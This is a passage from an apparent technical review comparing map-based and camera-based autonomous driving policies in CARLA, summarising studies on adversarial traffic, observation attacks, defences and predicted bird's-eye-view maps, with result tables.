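KING designed attacks with four adversarial cars for each policy, and both policies crashed in about 80% of scenarios. The crashes included cut-ins, head-on collisions and failures to give way at junctions. In two examples, the map-based policy misjudged what other drivers would do and drove into a junction without yielding, even though its map showed the other cars' exact positions.

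The policies may differ in robustness despite their equal crash rates, because KING searched for each policy's weaknesses separately and nearly always found one. A weaker attack, or a measure of how much the traffic had to change before each policy crashed, might have revealed a difference.

### Recent comparisons in scripted scenarios

*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona et al., 2025) tested eight planners in CARLA, including CaRL (the PPO agent with a ground-truth map) and TransFuser++ (the imitation policy with a camera and lidar). The tests used scripted pre-crash situations, which have the advantage of not being tuned to defeat a particular agent. The table shows average driving scores.

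| Test | CaRL (map) | TransFuser++ (sensors) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete routes | 74.4 | 53.6 |
| Individual scenarios | 42.8 | 55.9 |
| Negotiating with traffic at junctions | 47.9 | 79.3 |
| Avoiding obstacles | 35.5 | 33.7 |
| Braking and lane changing | 35.3 | 47.7 |

Atasever and colleagues conclude that privileged information helps most on long drives, where errors can accumulate, while a good sensor-based policy can compete in short encounters. But one set of routes, Longest6, strongly affects the averages in the first row. TransFuser++ scored 2.5 there and covered only 4.6% of the distance. It covered 89% on another set with routes of similar length, so something other than the difficulty of long drives may have caused the low score. Without Longest6, CaRL averages 76.6 and TransFuser++ 70.6, which reduces the gap from about 21 points to 6.

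CaRL's low score in individual scenarios came partly from getting stuck. On left turns at traffic lights, it completed 18% of the route without committing any offence and scored 18.0. TransFuser++ completed these routes and scored 92.9. Stopping safely at a junction is better for a passenger than crashing, but the driving score can be similar for both. The two agents also learned by different methods, so the experiment can't show how much of either result is due to the input.

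*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) swaps the inputs of two imitation planners, PLUTO and VAD, while keeping most of their planning design. PLUTO normally receives exact data about objects and lanes, and VAD works from several cameras. The tests use 220 routes from Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 44 types of scripted scenario.

| Planning design | Exact scene data | Features learned from cameras |
|---|---|---|
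| PLUTO | 64.74 | 61.37 |
| VAD | 48.76 | 44.31 |

Exact data added only 3.4 points to PLUTO's driving score and 4.5 to VAD's. Changing how VAD represented its path, weighted its training errors and filtered out uncertain objects added 12 points with the same camera input. So for these two planners, planning design mattered much more than exact data. Each figure is a single score, so a gap of three or four points could be partly chance.

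Two planners in the same benchmark receive ground-truth maps as images. The one given a colour image scored 51.10, while the one given 38 separate channels scored 41.30. Trumpp's group had found that separate channels worked better than colour with PPO. The results may differ because both networks in *Bench2Drive-Plan* were first trained on ordinary colour photographs, which gives a three-colour image an advantage. The colour image also included more past moments. A map's format can therefore change the result by more than the switch from exact data to camera features did.

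Other recent studies attack camera-based models without attacking an equivalent map-based model for comparison. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), for instance, reports that the closed-loop scores of UniAD and VAD declined notably when surrounding cars drove adversarially. This confirms that camera-based models are vulnerable, but it does not show that camera input causes the vulnerability.

### Training against hostile traffic

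Policies can also learn from the scenarios that make them crash. Hanselmann and colleagues collected about 300 adversarial scenarios in which AIM-BEV crashed but their privileged program could avoid a crash. They kept a fifth for testing and used the program's driving in the rest as new training examples. The table shows how often the policy crashed after different kinds of further training.

| Further training | Held-out attacks | Hand-written junction scenarios |
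|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary traffic only | 57.1% | 19.5% |
| Attacks only | 28.6% | 6.1% |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% |

Training on attacks more than halved the collision rate in the hand-written junction scenarios, so some of what the policy learned carried over to scenarios from a different source. Because its input didn't change, many of the original crashes must have come from gaps in its training rather than information missing from the map. Training on a mixture of attacks and ordinary traffic gave the best driving score at the junctions, 90.2. Training on attacks alone led to slightly fewer collisions, but the policy completed less of each route.

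*RiskStage* (2026) found a similar trade-off with three end-to-end models, which plan from sensor data. It varied the share of adversarial examples in their further training from none to all. All three models had the fewest collisions in open-loop tests on adversarial scenarios when they trained only on adversarial examples, but they did best in closed-loop tests with 25% or 50%. Open-loop gains can also overstate closed-loop improvement. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) trained UniAD on generated near-crashes and saw substantial gains in open loop but only a modest improvement in closed loop.

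Reinforcement-learning agents can learn to escape attacks without an expert's demonstration, but they need scenarios they can sometimes survive. An agent that crashes whatever it does gets no information about which action was better. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) therefore generates attacks that can be escaped, and selects them by predicting how likely the agent is to succeed at its current stage of training. Agents trained only on replayed traffic crashed in 18.7% of normal scenarios and 40.3% of adversarial ones. The best agents trained with selected attacks did better, but still crashed in 11.8% of normal scenarios and 31.4% of adversarial ones.

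An agent may also learn the patterns of one adversary generator instead of learning to avoid danger. *RCG* (2025), which bases its adversaries on real crashes, tests for this by training agents with several generators and evaluating them in seven kinds of scenario. It also repeats training and evaluation with four random seeds. Doing the same in SafeBench would have made its comparison of inputs much more informative.

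Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, applied adversarial training to agents that see only a front camera image of 84 × 84 pixels. They first trained two PPO cars to cross a junction, then kept those policies fixed and trained a third car to make them fail. They rewarded one version of this adversary for collisions and trained another without that reward, to test whether unusual driving alone could cause the cars to make mistakes. The adversary learned, for instance, to steer off the road while crossing the junction, which the cars had never seen in training.

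The researchers then let the two cars continue learning with the adversary on the road, which noticeably reduced their collisions and how much they steered off the road. So camera agents can become more robust to hostile driving without switching to map input. The experiment included no map-based agents, so we can't tell from it whether they would have needed less retraining.

Bird's-eye-view inputs can also help researchers attack a camera-based planner. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) first builds a copy of the planner that receives ground-truth bird's-eye-view information instead of images. A search can then quickly find how to move another vehicle to make this copy fail. The method discards attacks with no safe escape, turns the rest into realistic video and uses them to train the original planner. Because the copy receives the other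 vehicle's true position, the search mainly finds planning mistakes and is less likely to find scenes where the danger comes from the original planner failing to detect that vehicle in its camera images.

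## Tampered observations

In an observation attack, the traffic behaves normally, but the attacker changes the policy's input. For example, a child may be standing in the road in plain view while the input shows an empty road. An accurate bird's-eye-view map would show a danger created by hostile road users, but it helps against an observation attack only if the attacker can't alter the map or the data used to build it.

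### The worst allowed observation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe this problem as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. (They are not the group that built Roach.) It adds one element to an ordinary decision process: a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the policy when the true state is s. The attacker picks an observation ŝ from this set, and the policy acts on ŝ, but the world continues from s. The value of a fixed policy π under the strongest attack is

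V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Only the policy's choice of action depends on ŝ. The transition probabilities p and the reward R depend on the true state, so the child is still in the road whatever the input shows.

For example, suppose a child is 15 m away and the car has one decision left. Braking is worth 10 and holding speed is worth −100.

| What the input shows | Probability of braking | Expected value |
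|---|---|---|
| Child at 15 m (true) | 0.99 | 8.9 |
| Child at 18 m | 0.95 | 4.5 |
| No child | 0.20 | −78 |

The policy's worst case is 4.5 if the attacker can shift the child's position in the observation by at most 3 m, but −78 if the attacker can also erase the child. Whether the policy looks robust therefore depends on B(s), the set of observations the attacker can substitute in state s.

Tampering with observations differs from ordinary partial observability. Under partial observability, a policy can learn how often a child is hidden behind a van and act on the average, whereas an attacker chooses the worst observation every time. Tampering also differs from a change in how the world behaves, a distinction that *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) makes explicitly.

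Training a policy to drive well under normal conditions can make it easier to fool. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the best policy under normal conditions earns nothing once an attacker swaps the observations, while a policy that acts at random still earns something because it ignores them. They also prove that the attacker can reduce a policy's expected return by at most α times the largest change in its action probabilities across B(s), the set of observations the attacker can substitute in state s. Here α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802. Total returns then lie between −100 and 100, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 0.01. The bound is a good reason to train policies whose action probabilities change little when observations are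 altered, but it is a weak guarantee of their performance under attack.

### Where tampering can enter

An attacker can alter the camera's pixels, place something in the scene, exploit a weakness in the network that generates the map, or change the map data directly. The table shows how each kind of tampering reaches three types of policy.

| Entry point | Camera policy | Policy with a predicted map | Policy with a ground-truth map |
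|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pixels | Directly | Through the perception network | Not at all |
| Objects or markings in the scene | Directly | Through the perception network | Only if the map has a channel for them |
| Weakness in the map-drawing network | Only if the attack happens to transfer | Through the perception network | Not at all |
| Map data | Not at all | Directly | Directly |

A simulated agent with a ground-truth map will therefore show no drop under a pixel attack, just as it shows none at night.

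Pixel attacks can work without a new calculation for every image. *UniAda* (2026) tested hard-to-see changes that stay the same across images, and they caused both steering and acceleration errors in three end-to-end driving systems. *AD²* (2026) notes that researchers have done very little work on such attacks in closed loop, where errors can build up.

Markings in the scene can mislead camera policies too. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), black lines painted on CARLA's roads made camera-driven models leave their lanes and crash. The models seem to have partly mistaken the lines for a kerb or barrier. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) showed that a fixed object in the scene can lead a reinforcement-learning agent towards a state the attacker chose. A ground-truth map would leave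 out the painted lines, but a perception network might draw them as real road edges.

The network that draws the map can have its own weaknesses. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied two networks that predict lane lines and road boundaries from six cameras. Both tended to draw the two sides of a road as mirror images. Of 100 untampered scenes where one side of the road diverged, such as forks, one network drew 60 as symmetric and the other drew 31.

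Interference from the roadside made this worse. It left up to 44% of the targeted routes unreachable on the predicted map, though some of these failures would probably have happened anyway because the networks often misread forks. It also made more planned paths cross real road boundaries. In a small test with a real car, the predicted map of a symmetric road held up under interference. The map of an asymmetric road was mildly distorted when the interference came from a random position, and showed a false straight road when Lou and colleagues chose the position. These attacks don't always work. *TwinIR* (2026) found that an unaffected boundary can help the network keep the correct road shape.

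Attacks on map data usually require access to the systems that store or process it. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) describes such attacks on networks that predict where other road users will go, and reports that training on altered maps makes the networks more robust. *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (2024) examined two predictors that use an image as well as past movements. Very small changes to the image raised their prediction errors by at least 17% to 200%, and a car that planned with one of them could brake to a sudden stop from about 63 km/h.

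### Small changes to photographs and maps

Researchers often limit how much an attack can change any one pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a common limit is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Nobody would notice such a change, but when Zhang and colleagues applied it to the video game Pong, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent's score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

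Small changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up across many numbers. One 384 × 160 colour image contains 184,320 numbers. Suppose part of a network adds them all up, with weights of +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can change every number by 1/255 in the harmful direction and shift the total by 184,320 × 0.01/255 ≈ 7.2. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.02.

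On a map where every cell is 0 or 1, the same limit lets an attacker change a 0 to 0.004, which doesn't add or remove an object. If the software rounds each cell before the policy receives it, the change disappears, and the attacker would need one about 128 times as large to flip a cell. Without rounding, many tiny changes can add up as they do in a photograph. Roach's map also has grey levels for traffic lights and broken lane markings, so its software would have to round to those levels too.

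Even a tight limit on the number of altered cells can allow an attack that erases a pedestrian, although the attack changes each of those cells by the maximum amount. A pedestrian's box on Roach's map can be as small as 8 × 8 pixels in each of four channels, so erasing it changes 256 of 552,960 numbers, or less than 0.05%. On the map from Jaeger's group, a pedestrian at true scale is a single pixel.

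Rounding doesn't solve the problem when a network predicts the map from camera images. An attacker can make small changes to the images, and the network may then leave out the pedestrian entirely. The resulting map still contains only valid zeros and ones, so rounding doesn't change it.

### Detectors with and without a bird's-eye view

Some of the evidence for the robustness of bird's-eye views comes from object detectors, which locate road users in camera images but don't drive. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares detectors that use bird's-eye-view features internally with detectors that don't. The detectors with these features were more robust to *localization attacks*, which try to make a detector misjudge an object's position, heading and speed, but not to *classification attacks*, which try to make it mistake one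 kind of object for another.

The clearest comparison is between four detectors that use the same type of image network and perform similarly on unaltered images. BEVDet and BEVDepth use bird's-eye-view features, while FCOS3D and PGD-Det do not. The table shows each detector's nuScenes detection score, which combines how many objects it finds with how accurately it describes them, and a higher score is better. Pixel attacks make slight changes across an image, and patch attacks cover part of an object with a visible pattern.

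| Attack | BEVDet | BEVDepth | FCOS3D | PGD-Det |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.417 | 0.395 | 0.409 |
| Pixels, classification | 0.112 | 0.144 | 0.154 | 0.170 |
| Pixels, localization | 0.141 | 0.169 | 0.110 | 0.111 |
| Patch, classification | 0.118 | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.113 |
| Patch, localization | 0.156 | 0.175 | 0.130 | 0.162 |

Under pixel localization attacks, BEVDepth scored 53% higher than PGD-Det. The advantage of bird's-eye-view features was less consistent under patch attacks, where BEVDet did slightly worse than PGD-Det. Under pixel classification attacks, both detectors without bird's-eye-view features did better. Every attack in the table was digital and assumed full knowledge of the detector. Even the best score under attack was less than half the normal score, so the more robust detectors were still badly impaired.

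*Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The bird's-eye-view detectors it tested coped better with most blur and digital distortion, but were more vulnerable to deliberate pixel changes and to most patches. Under a pixel attack limited to very small changes, the average precision of BEVFormer, the best camera-only detector on normal images, fell from 37.0 to 6.3, and it began to report many objects in empty places. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a grid covering the whole area gives an attacker many empty cells in which to create false objects.

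The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhu's group attacked the detectors' whole training objective, without separating location from classification. The groups also disagree about whether DETR3D, one of the most robust models in both studies, is a bird's-eye-view detector. Xie and colleagues count it as one, but Zhu's group doesn't. In Xie's results, DETR3D beat the larger single-frame BEVFormer under all four attacks in the table, as Zhu's classification would predict. The advantage under localization attacks remains for BEVDepth and, when the attacks change pixels, for BEVDet, but it's too narrow to support a general claim that a bird's-eye view resists tampering.

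### Lidar alone and lidar with a camera

SafeBench includes a separate test of detectors. Xu and colleagues placed objects in front of a stationary car in CARLA and varied vehicle type and colour, pedestrian appearance, and the direction objects faced. They compared SECOND, which uses only lidar, with CLOCs, which uses lidar and camera images. The table shows average precision for cars at the middle of three difficulty levels. The second measure scores only how well the boxes match when seen from above, so "bird's-eye view" here describes the scoring, not the detector's input.

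| Measure and detector | Normal data | Altered data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D boxes, lidar only | 86.81% | 59.81% | 27.00 points |
| 3D boxes, lidar and camera | 76.50% | 61.98% | 14.52 points |
| Boxes from above, lidar only | 88.92% | 63.64% | 25.28 points |
| Boxes from above, lidar and camera | 82.01% | 76.64% | 5.37 points |

The lidar-only detector did better than the combined one on normal data but worse on altered data. Xu's group suggests that the two sensors make up for each other's weaknesses. That is plausible, but the detectors also differ in design, and the combined detector led by only 2.17 points for 3D boxes on altered data. A second sensor helps less if the attacker can tamper with both. In Zhu's study, combined detectors resisted changes to the images much better than camera-only ones. But when the attack also altered the lidar data, BEVFusion, which relies heavily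 on images, became more vulnerable than another combined model.

SafeBench's detector test doesn't involve the map and camera agents from its traffic scenarios. No study seems to have directly attacked matched map-based and camera-based reinforcement-learning policies. A useful study would put the same object or marking in front of both cars and have the map-based policy drive from a predicted map. Giving both inputs the same numerical limit on pixel changes would not make the attacks equal.

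### Attacks on the steering command

Some attackers alter the policy's output instead of the observation. In *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues disturbed the steering of two cars as they overtook traffic on a CARLA freeway. One used a modular pipeline, which plans a path from map information and follows it with a conventional controller. The other used an end-to-end SAC agent with labelled camera images.

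The modular pipeline was more resilient than the SAC agent. On a scale where 1 is the steering system's mechanical limit, most attacks on the pipeline succeeded only when the average disturbance exceeded about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the SAC agent. Successful attacks on the pipeline also took longer to cause a collision, an average of 1.14 seconds compared with 0.87.

Wu and colleagues attribute the map-based system's better result to its controller, which constantly steers the car back towards its planned path. They also suspect that the SAC agent's reward led it to favour speed over precise steering. Because the observations were intact and the two systems differed in input and almost everything else, the result is weak evidence of which input is safer.

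### Defences

Training on tampered observations is the obvious defence, but it can fail badly. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps for a simulated humanoid robot, the PPO agent earned a reward of 234 under normal conditions, compared with 5,271 for ordinary PPO. Their alternative, SA-PPO, leaves the training observations unchanged and adds a penalty for how much the policy's action would change under the worst allowed observation. The table shows average rewards for three simulated robots, along with each agent's lowest result from five kinds of attack.

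| Robot | PPO, normal | PPO, attacked | SA-PPO, normal | SA-PPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

These robots receive lists of numbers, so the results may not carry over to images or maps. Wang (2024), in *Robust AI based perception and guidance for autonomous vehicles*, applies a similar constraint to driving, using a PPO agent with image input in CARLA roundabouts. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) combines such a constraint with a learned attacker that has a limited budget and must save its attacks for dangerous moments. The driving agent in that study receives 26 numbers instead of a map or camera images. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, also train against a learned attacker, and report a success rate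 at least 27.9% better than earlier methods.

A policy that barely reacts to small changes could also miss real ones. If B(s), the set of allowed observations, includes some with a child and some without, the penalty pushes the policy to act the same way in both cases. The policy can slow down every time or ignore the child every time, and only the reward favours slowing down. B(s) therefore has to cover plausible tampering without treating important differences as noise.

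Other defences try to detect the attack. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) aims to detect altered observations and clean them before the policy acts. *AD²* and Wang add attack detectors to driving systems. The car still needs a safe way to continue or stop after a detector flags an attack.

Memory can help if the attacker hasn't altered the earlier images. Across the pixel and patch attacks that Xie's group ran, a version of BEVDepth that also used a clean earlier frame averaged 0.214, compared with 0.149 for the version without one. When the group attacked every frame, the larger BEVFormer scored slightly lower with memory (0.145) than without it (0.159), because errors carried over from one frame to the next.

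Lou and colleagues found that further training map-drawing networks on asymmetric roads improved the maps and weakened their own attack. This addresses a known weakness but may leave others. All these defences also depend on the training itself being sound. In a study described by Duckietown, a platform for small self-driving robots, tampering with a camera-based PPO agent's observations or rewards during training taught it to drive in circles or against the direction of the road.

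## Predicting the map from cameras

In CARLA, networks that predict a map from camera images draw roads fairly well but have largely failed to draw pedestrians. How much their mistakes harm the driving depends on where they occur in the map, especially on whether they affect the planned route.

### From pixels to a top-down grid

*CycleBEV* (2026) describes the usual design. An image network turns each camera image into a coarser grid of learned features. A *view transformation* moves the features onto a top-down grid around the car, and a decoder turns that grid into a semantic map. The view transformation is the hard part because a pixel gives the direction of an object but not its distance.

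Researchers usually score the map by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. If the network draws a 4.5 m long car 1 m too far ahead, the IoU is 3.5/5.5 ≈ 0.64. If it draws a 0.5 m wide pedestrian 0.5 m too far to one side, the IoU is 0.

Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, made the network estimate the missing distance. For each pixel it predicts a set of features c and a probability α for each distance d, from 4 m to 45 m in steps of 1 m. It then places the features at every distance, scaled by the probability:

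c_d = α_d c.

Suppose a pixel shows part of a parked van, and the network gives a probability of 0.7 to a distance of 20 m and 0.3 to 21 m. The pixel's features are multiplied by 0.7 at the 20 m point and by 0.3 at the 21 m point. The camera's *calibration*, meaning its position, angle and lens properties, determines where each point lies on the ground. Each grid cell sums the features of the points that fall into it from all the cameras. Distance labels aren't needed, because training also uses errors in the final map to adjust the distance probabilities. When the distance is unclear, the network can spread the features along the whole line of sight.

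*Simple-BEV* (Harley, Fang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the grid instead. Its network takes a block of points around the car, projects each point into the camera images, reads the features there and averages them across cameras. It doesn't estimate distance, so all points on one line of sight get the same features, and later layers have to determine where on that line the van is.

This *sampling* gives every visible point a value, whereas *splatting*, the method of Philion and Fidler, can leave gaps far from the car. If the 384-pixel camera from the earlier example has features at an eighth of the image's resolution, neighbouring columns of features are 8 × 30/192 = 1.25 m apart at a distance of 30 m, so splatting leaves some cells of a half-metre grid empty. In Harley's tests, splatting was slightly better at short range and sampling at long range.

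A third approach is *attention*, in which each cell takes a weighted average of features from several places, using weights the network learns. BEVFormer starts from the same projected points as Simple-BEV but takes about ten times as many samples, at learned offsets. The Cross-View Transformer compares each cell with locations across all the images. Dos Santos, Antonelo and Couto explain the geometry behind this comparison in *An Initial Study of Bird's-Eye View Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*. A pixel at image position x corresponds to the direction R⁻¹K⁻¹x, where K describes the lens and R the camera's rotation. If the camera is at t, the pixel can show a point X only if this direction lines up with X − t. Because the exact position of X is unknown, the network learns a code for each map cell and another for each pixel's direction. It gives the most weight to pixels whose direction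 and appearance best match the cell.

Harley and colleagues compared these methods with the same image network, resolution and training settings. The table shows the IoU for vehicles on nuScenes.

| View transformation | Vehicle IoU |
|---|---|
| Splatting without distance estimates | 0.431 |
| Splatting with distance estimates | 0.444 |
| Deformable attention | 0.465 |
| Sampling | 0.474 |
| Deformable attention at several resolutions, as in BEVFormer | 0.489 |

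The whole range is less than 0.06. Raising the batch size from 2 to 40 added nearly 0.14 to the sampling model's score. Radar raised the score from 0.474 to 0.557 and lidar to 0.608, probably because both sensors measure distance directly. So a newer view transformation isn't necessarily the best way to improve a predicted map.

### Replacing parts of Roach's map

Özsüer and colleagues adapted Simple-BEV to CARLA to find out how much of Roach's ground-truth map a network could replace. They used three cameras, facing forwards and 60° to each side, and 20 hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot, with some disturbances added to its actions. Simple-BEV normally needs a separate network for each class. That would be too slow for reinforcement learning, where the policy needs a new map at every step, so their version predicted all the classes at once. They also trained a version that predicted only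 roads and lane lines.

| Network | Road IoU | Lane-line IoU | Vehicle IoU | Pedestrian IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four classes | 0.788 | 0.132 | 0.403 | 0.013 |
| Roads and lane lines only | 0.924 | 0.756 | – | – |

Pedestrians take up very little of the map. Even one of Roach's enlarged pedestrians can cover just 64 of 36,864 pixels, so a network that leaves the pedestrian out can still get more than 99.8% of the pixels right. Özsüer's group gave pedestrian pixels 15 times the normal weight in training, but this didn't solve the problem.

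All the driving tests therefore kept ground-truth vehicles and pedestrians and replaced other parts of the map one at a time. Driving scores here range from 0 to 1, and most are averages over three runs, reported with the standard deviation.

| Map given to the policy | Driving score | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full ground truth | 0.778 ± 0.192 | 0.927 |
| Predicted roads and lane lines | 0.729 ± 0.196 | 0.844 |
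| No roads or lane lines | 0.868 ± 0.119 | 1.109 |
| Target heatmap instead of the route | 0.018 ± 0.012 | 0.027 |
| Predicted route | 0.484 (one run) | 0.574 |
| True red-light signal instead of stop zones | 0.747 ± 0.073 | 0.908 |
| Predicted red-light signal instead of stop zones | 0.659 ± 0.141 | 0.779 |

Swapping in predicted roads and lane lines, without retraining the policy, lowered the score by only 0.049 points. The standard error of the difference is about 0.16, so the drop is well within the variation between runs. However, Özsüer and colleagues noticed that the agent could drive even when the predicted roads were badly wrong. They suspected that it was following the planned route and ignoring the roads.

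To test this, they removed the road and lane channels and trained a new agent, which scored 0.868. They took this as an improvement, but the agent's recorded route completion was 1.109, above the possible maximum of 1. With completion capped at 1, its infraction score of 0.768 would give a driving score of about 0.77, level with the agent that used the full map. So the road and lane channels seem to add little when the policy has a route, but the test doesn't show that removing them helps.

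Next, they restored those channels and replaced the route with a *target heatmap*, a blurred spot marking the next point the car should reach. The new agent completed less than 3% of its routes, even with a perfect map of the roads and traffic. The earlier agent had evidently relied on the drawn route for path planning, and the new one couldn't learn to plan a path from a destination alone. The earlier agent therefore barely used the roads on the map, which also explains why predicting them did so little harm.

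Özsüer's group then built a network that predicts the route from the true road and lane channels and the car's next five target points, which come from satellite positioning. An agent trained on these predicted routes scored 0.484 after 20 million training steps, twice as many as Roach usually uses. It committed fewer infractions than the full-map agent but completed much less of its routes.

For traffic lights, they trained a classifier to decide from the front camera whether a red light currently applied to the car. When they gave the policy the true answer as one extra number beside its speed, the policy scored less than 0.05, apparently because it ignored the number. When they gave it the same bit by filling a whole map channel with ones or zeros, it scored 0.747. With the classifier's predictions in that channel, it scored 0.659.

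No agent in the study drove with all these predictions at once, and none used predictions of vehicles or pedestrians. The scores therefore don't measure how well Roach would drive on cameras alone.

### Why exploration produces bad maps

The perception network learned from recordings of competent driving, so in most of its training images the car was in or near its lane and pointed along the road. A reinforcement-learning agent starts with almost random actions, so it may mount the kerb, stop sideways across the street, or end up with its cameras a metre from the parked van. Özsüer and colleagues found that the network failed much more severely in such unfamiliar situations than they would have expected from its IoU on recorded data. The usual ways of varying training images didn't fix this.

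Bad maps also make learning harder. If the map shows open road where there is a wall, the agent loses reward for hitting something the map doesn't show. It may then learn that open road is dangerous and have to unlearn this later. Imitation learning largely avoids this problem during training because it uses recordings of competent driving, but the problem returns when the policy drifts out of its lane.

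One possible solution, borrowed from DAgger, is to keep adding the agent's own views to the perception network's training data. Developers could do this in CARLA because it can supply the true map for any view. The network would then train on the situations that the current policy creates. This would be much harder on real roads, because it would require thousands of images from cars that have made dangerous mistakes, such as mounting the kerb.

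### When a better IoU means worse driving

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of Bird's-Eye-View Maps from Cross-View Transformers* (Dos Santos, Antonelo and Couto, 2026) tested how predicted maps affect a policy that had learned by imitation from ground-truth maps of the road, the planned route and the lane boundaries. The roads had no other traffic and the traffic lights were off, so the policy only had to follow the route. The researchers replaced the true maps with predictions from four cameras and a sparse route map, without retraining the policy.

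They ran five episodes in the training town and five in a new town, and ended each episode at the first infraction. With true maps, the policy committed no infractions in any of the ten episodes, so its planning error on these routes was essentially zero and the failures with predicted maps were all due to perception error. In the table, IoU is the average over the three channels on the new town's test data. UNet is an ordinary convolutional network with no built-in camera geometry, and the other models are Cross-View Transformers.

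| Source of the map | IoU, new town | Distance, training town | Distance, new town | Clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 1 | 598 m | 604 m | 10 of 10 |
| Three channels, small dataset | 0.670 | 159 m | 27 m | 0 of 10 |
| Six channels, large dataset, weighted | 0.567 | 261 m | 106 m | 1 of 10 |
| UNet, small dataset | 0.562 | 115 m | 22 m | 0 of 10 |
| Six channels, large dataset | 0.552 | 151 m | 52 m | 0 of 10 |
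| Six channels, small dataset | 0.446 | 120 m | 28 m | 0 of 10 |

The reported distances seem inconsistent. Dos Santos and colleagues give the route length as about 1,241 m, but list the true-map policy at 598 m and 604 m even though it finished every episode. Comparing each model with the true-map policy is therefore safer than relying on the absolute distances. The weighted model covered 44% of that policy's distance in the training town and 18% in the new town. The model with the highest IoU covered 27% and 4%. The researchers also say this model drove the shortest distance, but their own data show that UNet did in both towns.

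IoU was a poor measure of how well a network would drive because most of a route is straight. If junctions make up 5% of the data, a network that scores 0.9 on straight roads and 0.1 at junctions averages 0.86. A network that scores 0.8 everywhere has a lower average but is much more likely to get the car round a corner. The group's earlier study had found this pattern, with UNet sometimes better on straight roads and the Cross-View Transformer better at turns and junctions.

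The weighted model was meant to correct the imbalance. The researchers estimated how common each combination of steering and throttle was in the training data, then weighted each example by the inverse. If a sharp turn was a tenth as common as driving straight, it counted ten times as much. Weighting barely changed the network's IoU, but it increased the distance driven by 73% in the training town and doubled it in the new one.

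Most failures happened at curves and junctions. At one left turn in the new town, the IoU of the route channel was 0.156 for the weighted model and 0.092 for the unweighted one, and neither car made the turn. At a curve in the training town, the same models scored 0.586 and 0.669, and both cars completed the curve. The three-channel model didn't predict that curve. It had trained on about a tenth as many images, without the disturbances that pushed the car off its usual path in the larger dataset. Its data may therefore explain its weakness at curves.

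Each town had only five episodes, so the exact ranking could easily change. Even so, the two Cross-View Transformers trained on the small dataset drove almost the same distance in the new town, 27 m and 28 m, despite IoUs of 0.670 and 0.446. The test was easier than normal traffic. On the new town's data, the six-channel models had an IoU of at most 0.24 for vehicles and 0.0003 for pedestrians.

### Reinforcement learning on bird's-eye-view features

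A policy can also use the top-down grid of features directly instead of a finished map. *Hierarchical End-to-End Autonomous Driving* does this with PPO and the lift-and-splat method. Its policy has a memory and also receives 18 numbers about the road, the car and the route. It trained in one CARLA town and was tested in seven, including that one. A test drive counted as a success if the car went 128 steps without a collision.

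The comparison agents also learned from camera images with PPO-style reinforcement learning, but used a conventional image network that left the features in the camera's perspective. The table shows the average collision rate in each setting.

| Agent | Cameras | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional features | 3 × 60° | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Conventional features | 3 × 120° | 0.51 | 0.52 |
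| Bird's-eye-view features | 3 × 120° | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | 6 × 60° | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The fairest comparison is between the two agents with three 120° cameras. The paper lists the conventional agent's average collision rate in light traffic as 0.59, but its results for the seven towns average 0.51, the figure shown here. The bird's-eye-view features reduced collisions by about 40% in light traffic and by more than half in heavy traffic. The advantage wasn't limited to the training town. In the six unfamiliar towns, the collision rate in light traffic was 0.32 with the bird's-eye-view features and 0.54 for the conventional agent.

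This is some of the most direct evidence that a top-down layout can help a reinforcement-learning agent whose only view of the street comes from cameras. Neither agent's images revealed hidden road users, so privileged information about them can't explain the gap. But the image networks differed in more than layout. The bird's-eye-view network had already trained on nuScenes, and the researchers suspect that the conventional network was too weak to use the wider images. They report no repeated training runs.

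A low collision rate didn't always mean good driving. In one town, the six-camera agent collided in only 12% of drives in light traffic, but it apparently wasn't following the route. All four agents in that town were far from the next route point on average, and their direction of travel was almost unrelated to the direction of that point.

### Bad weather and lost cameras

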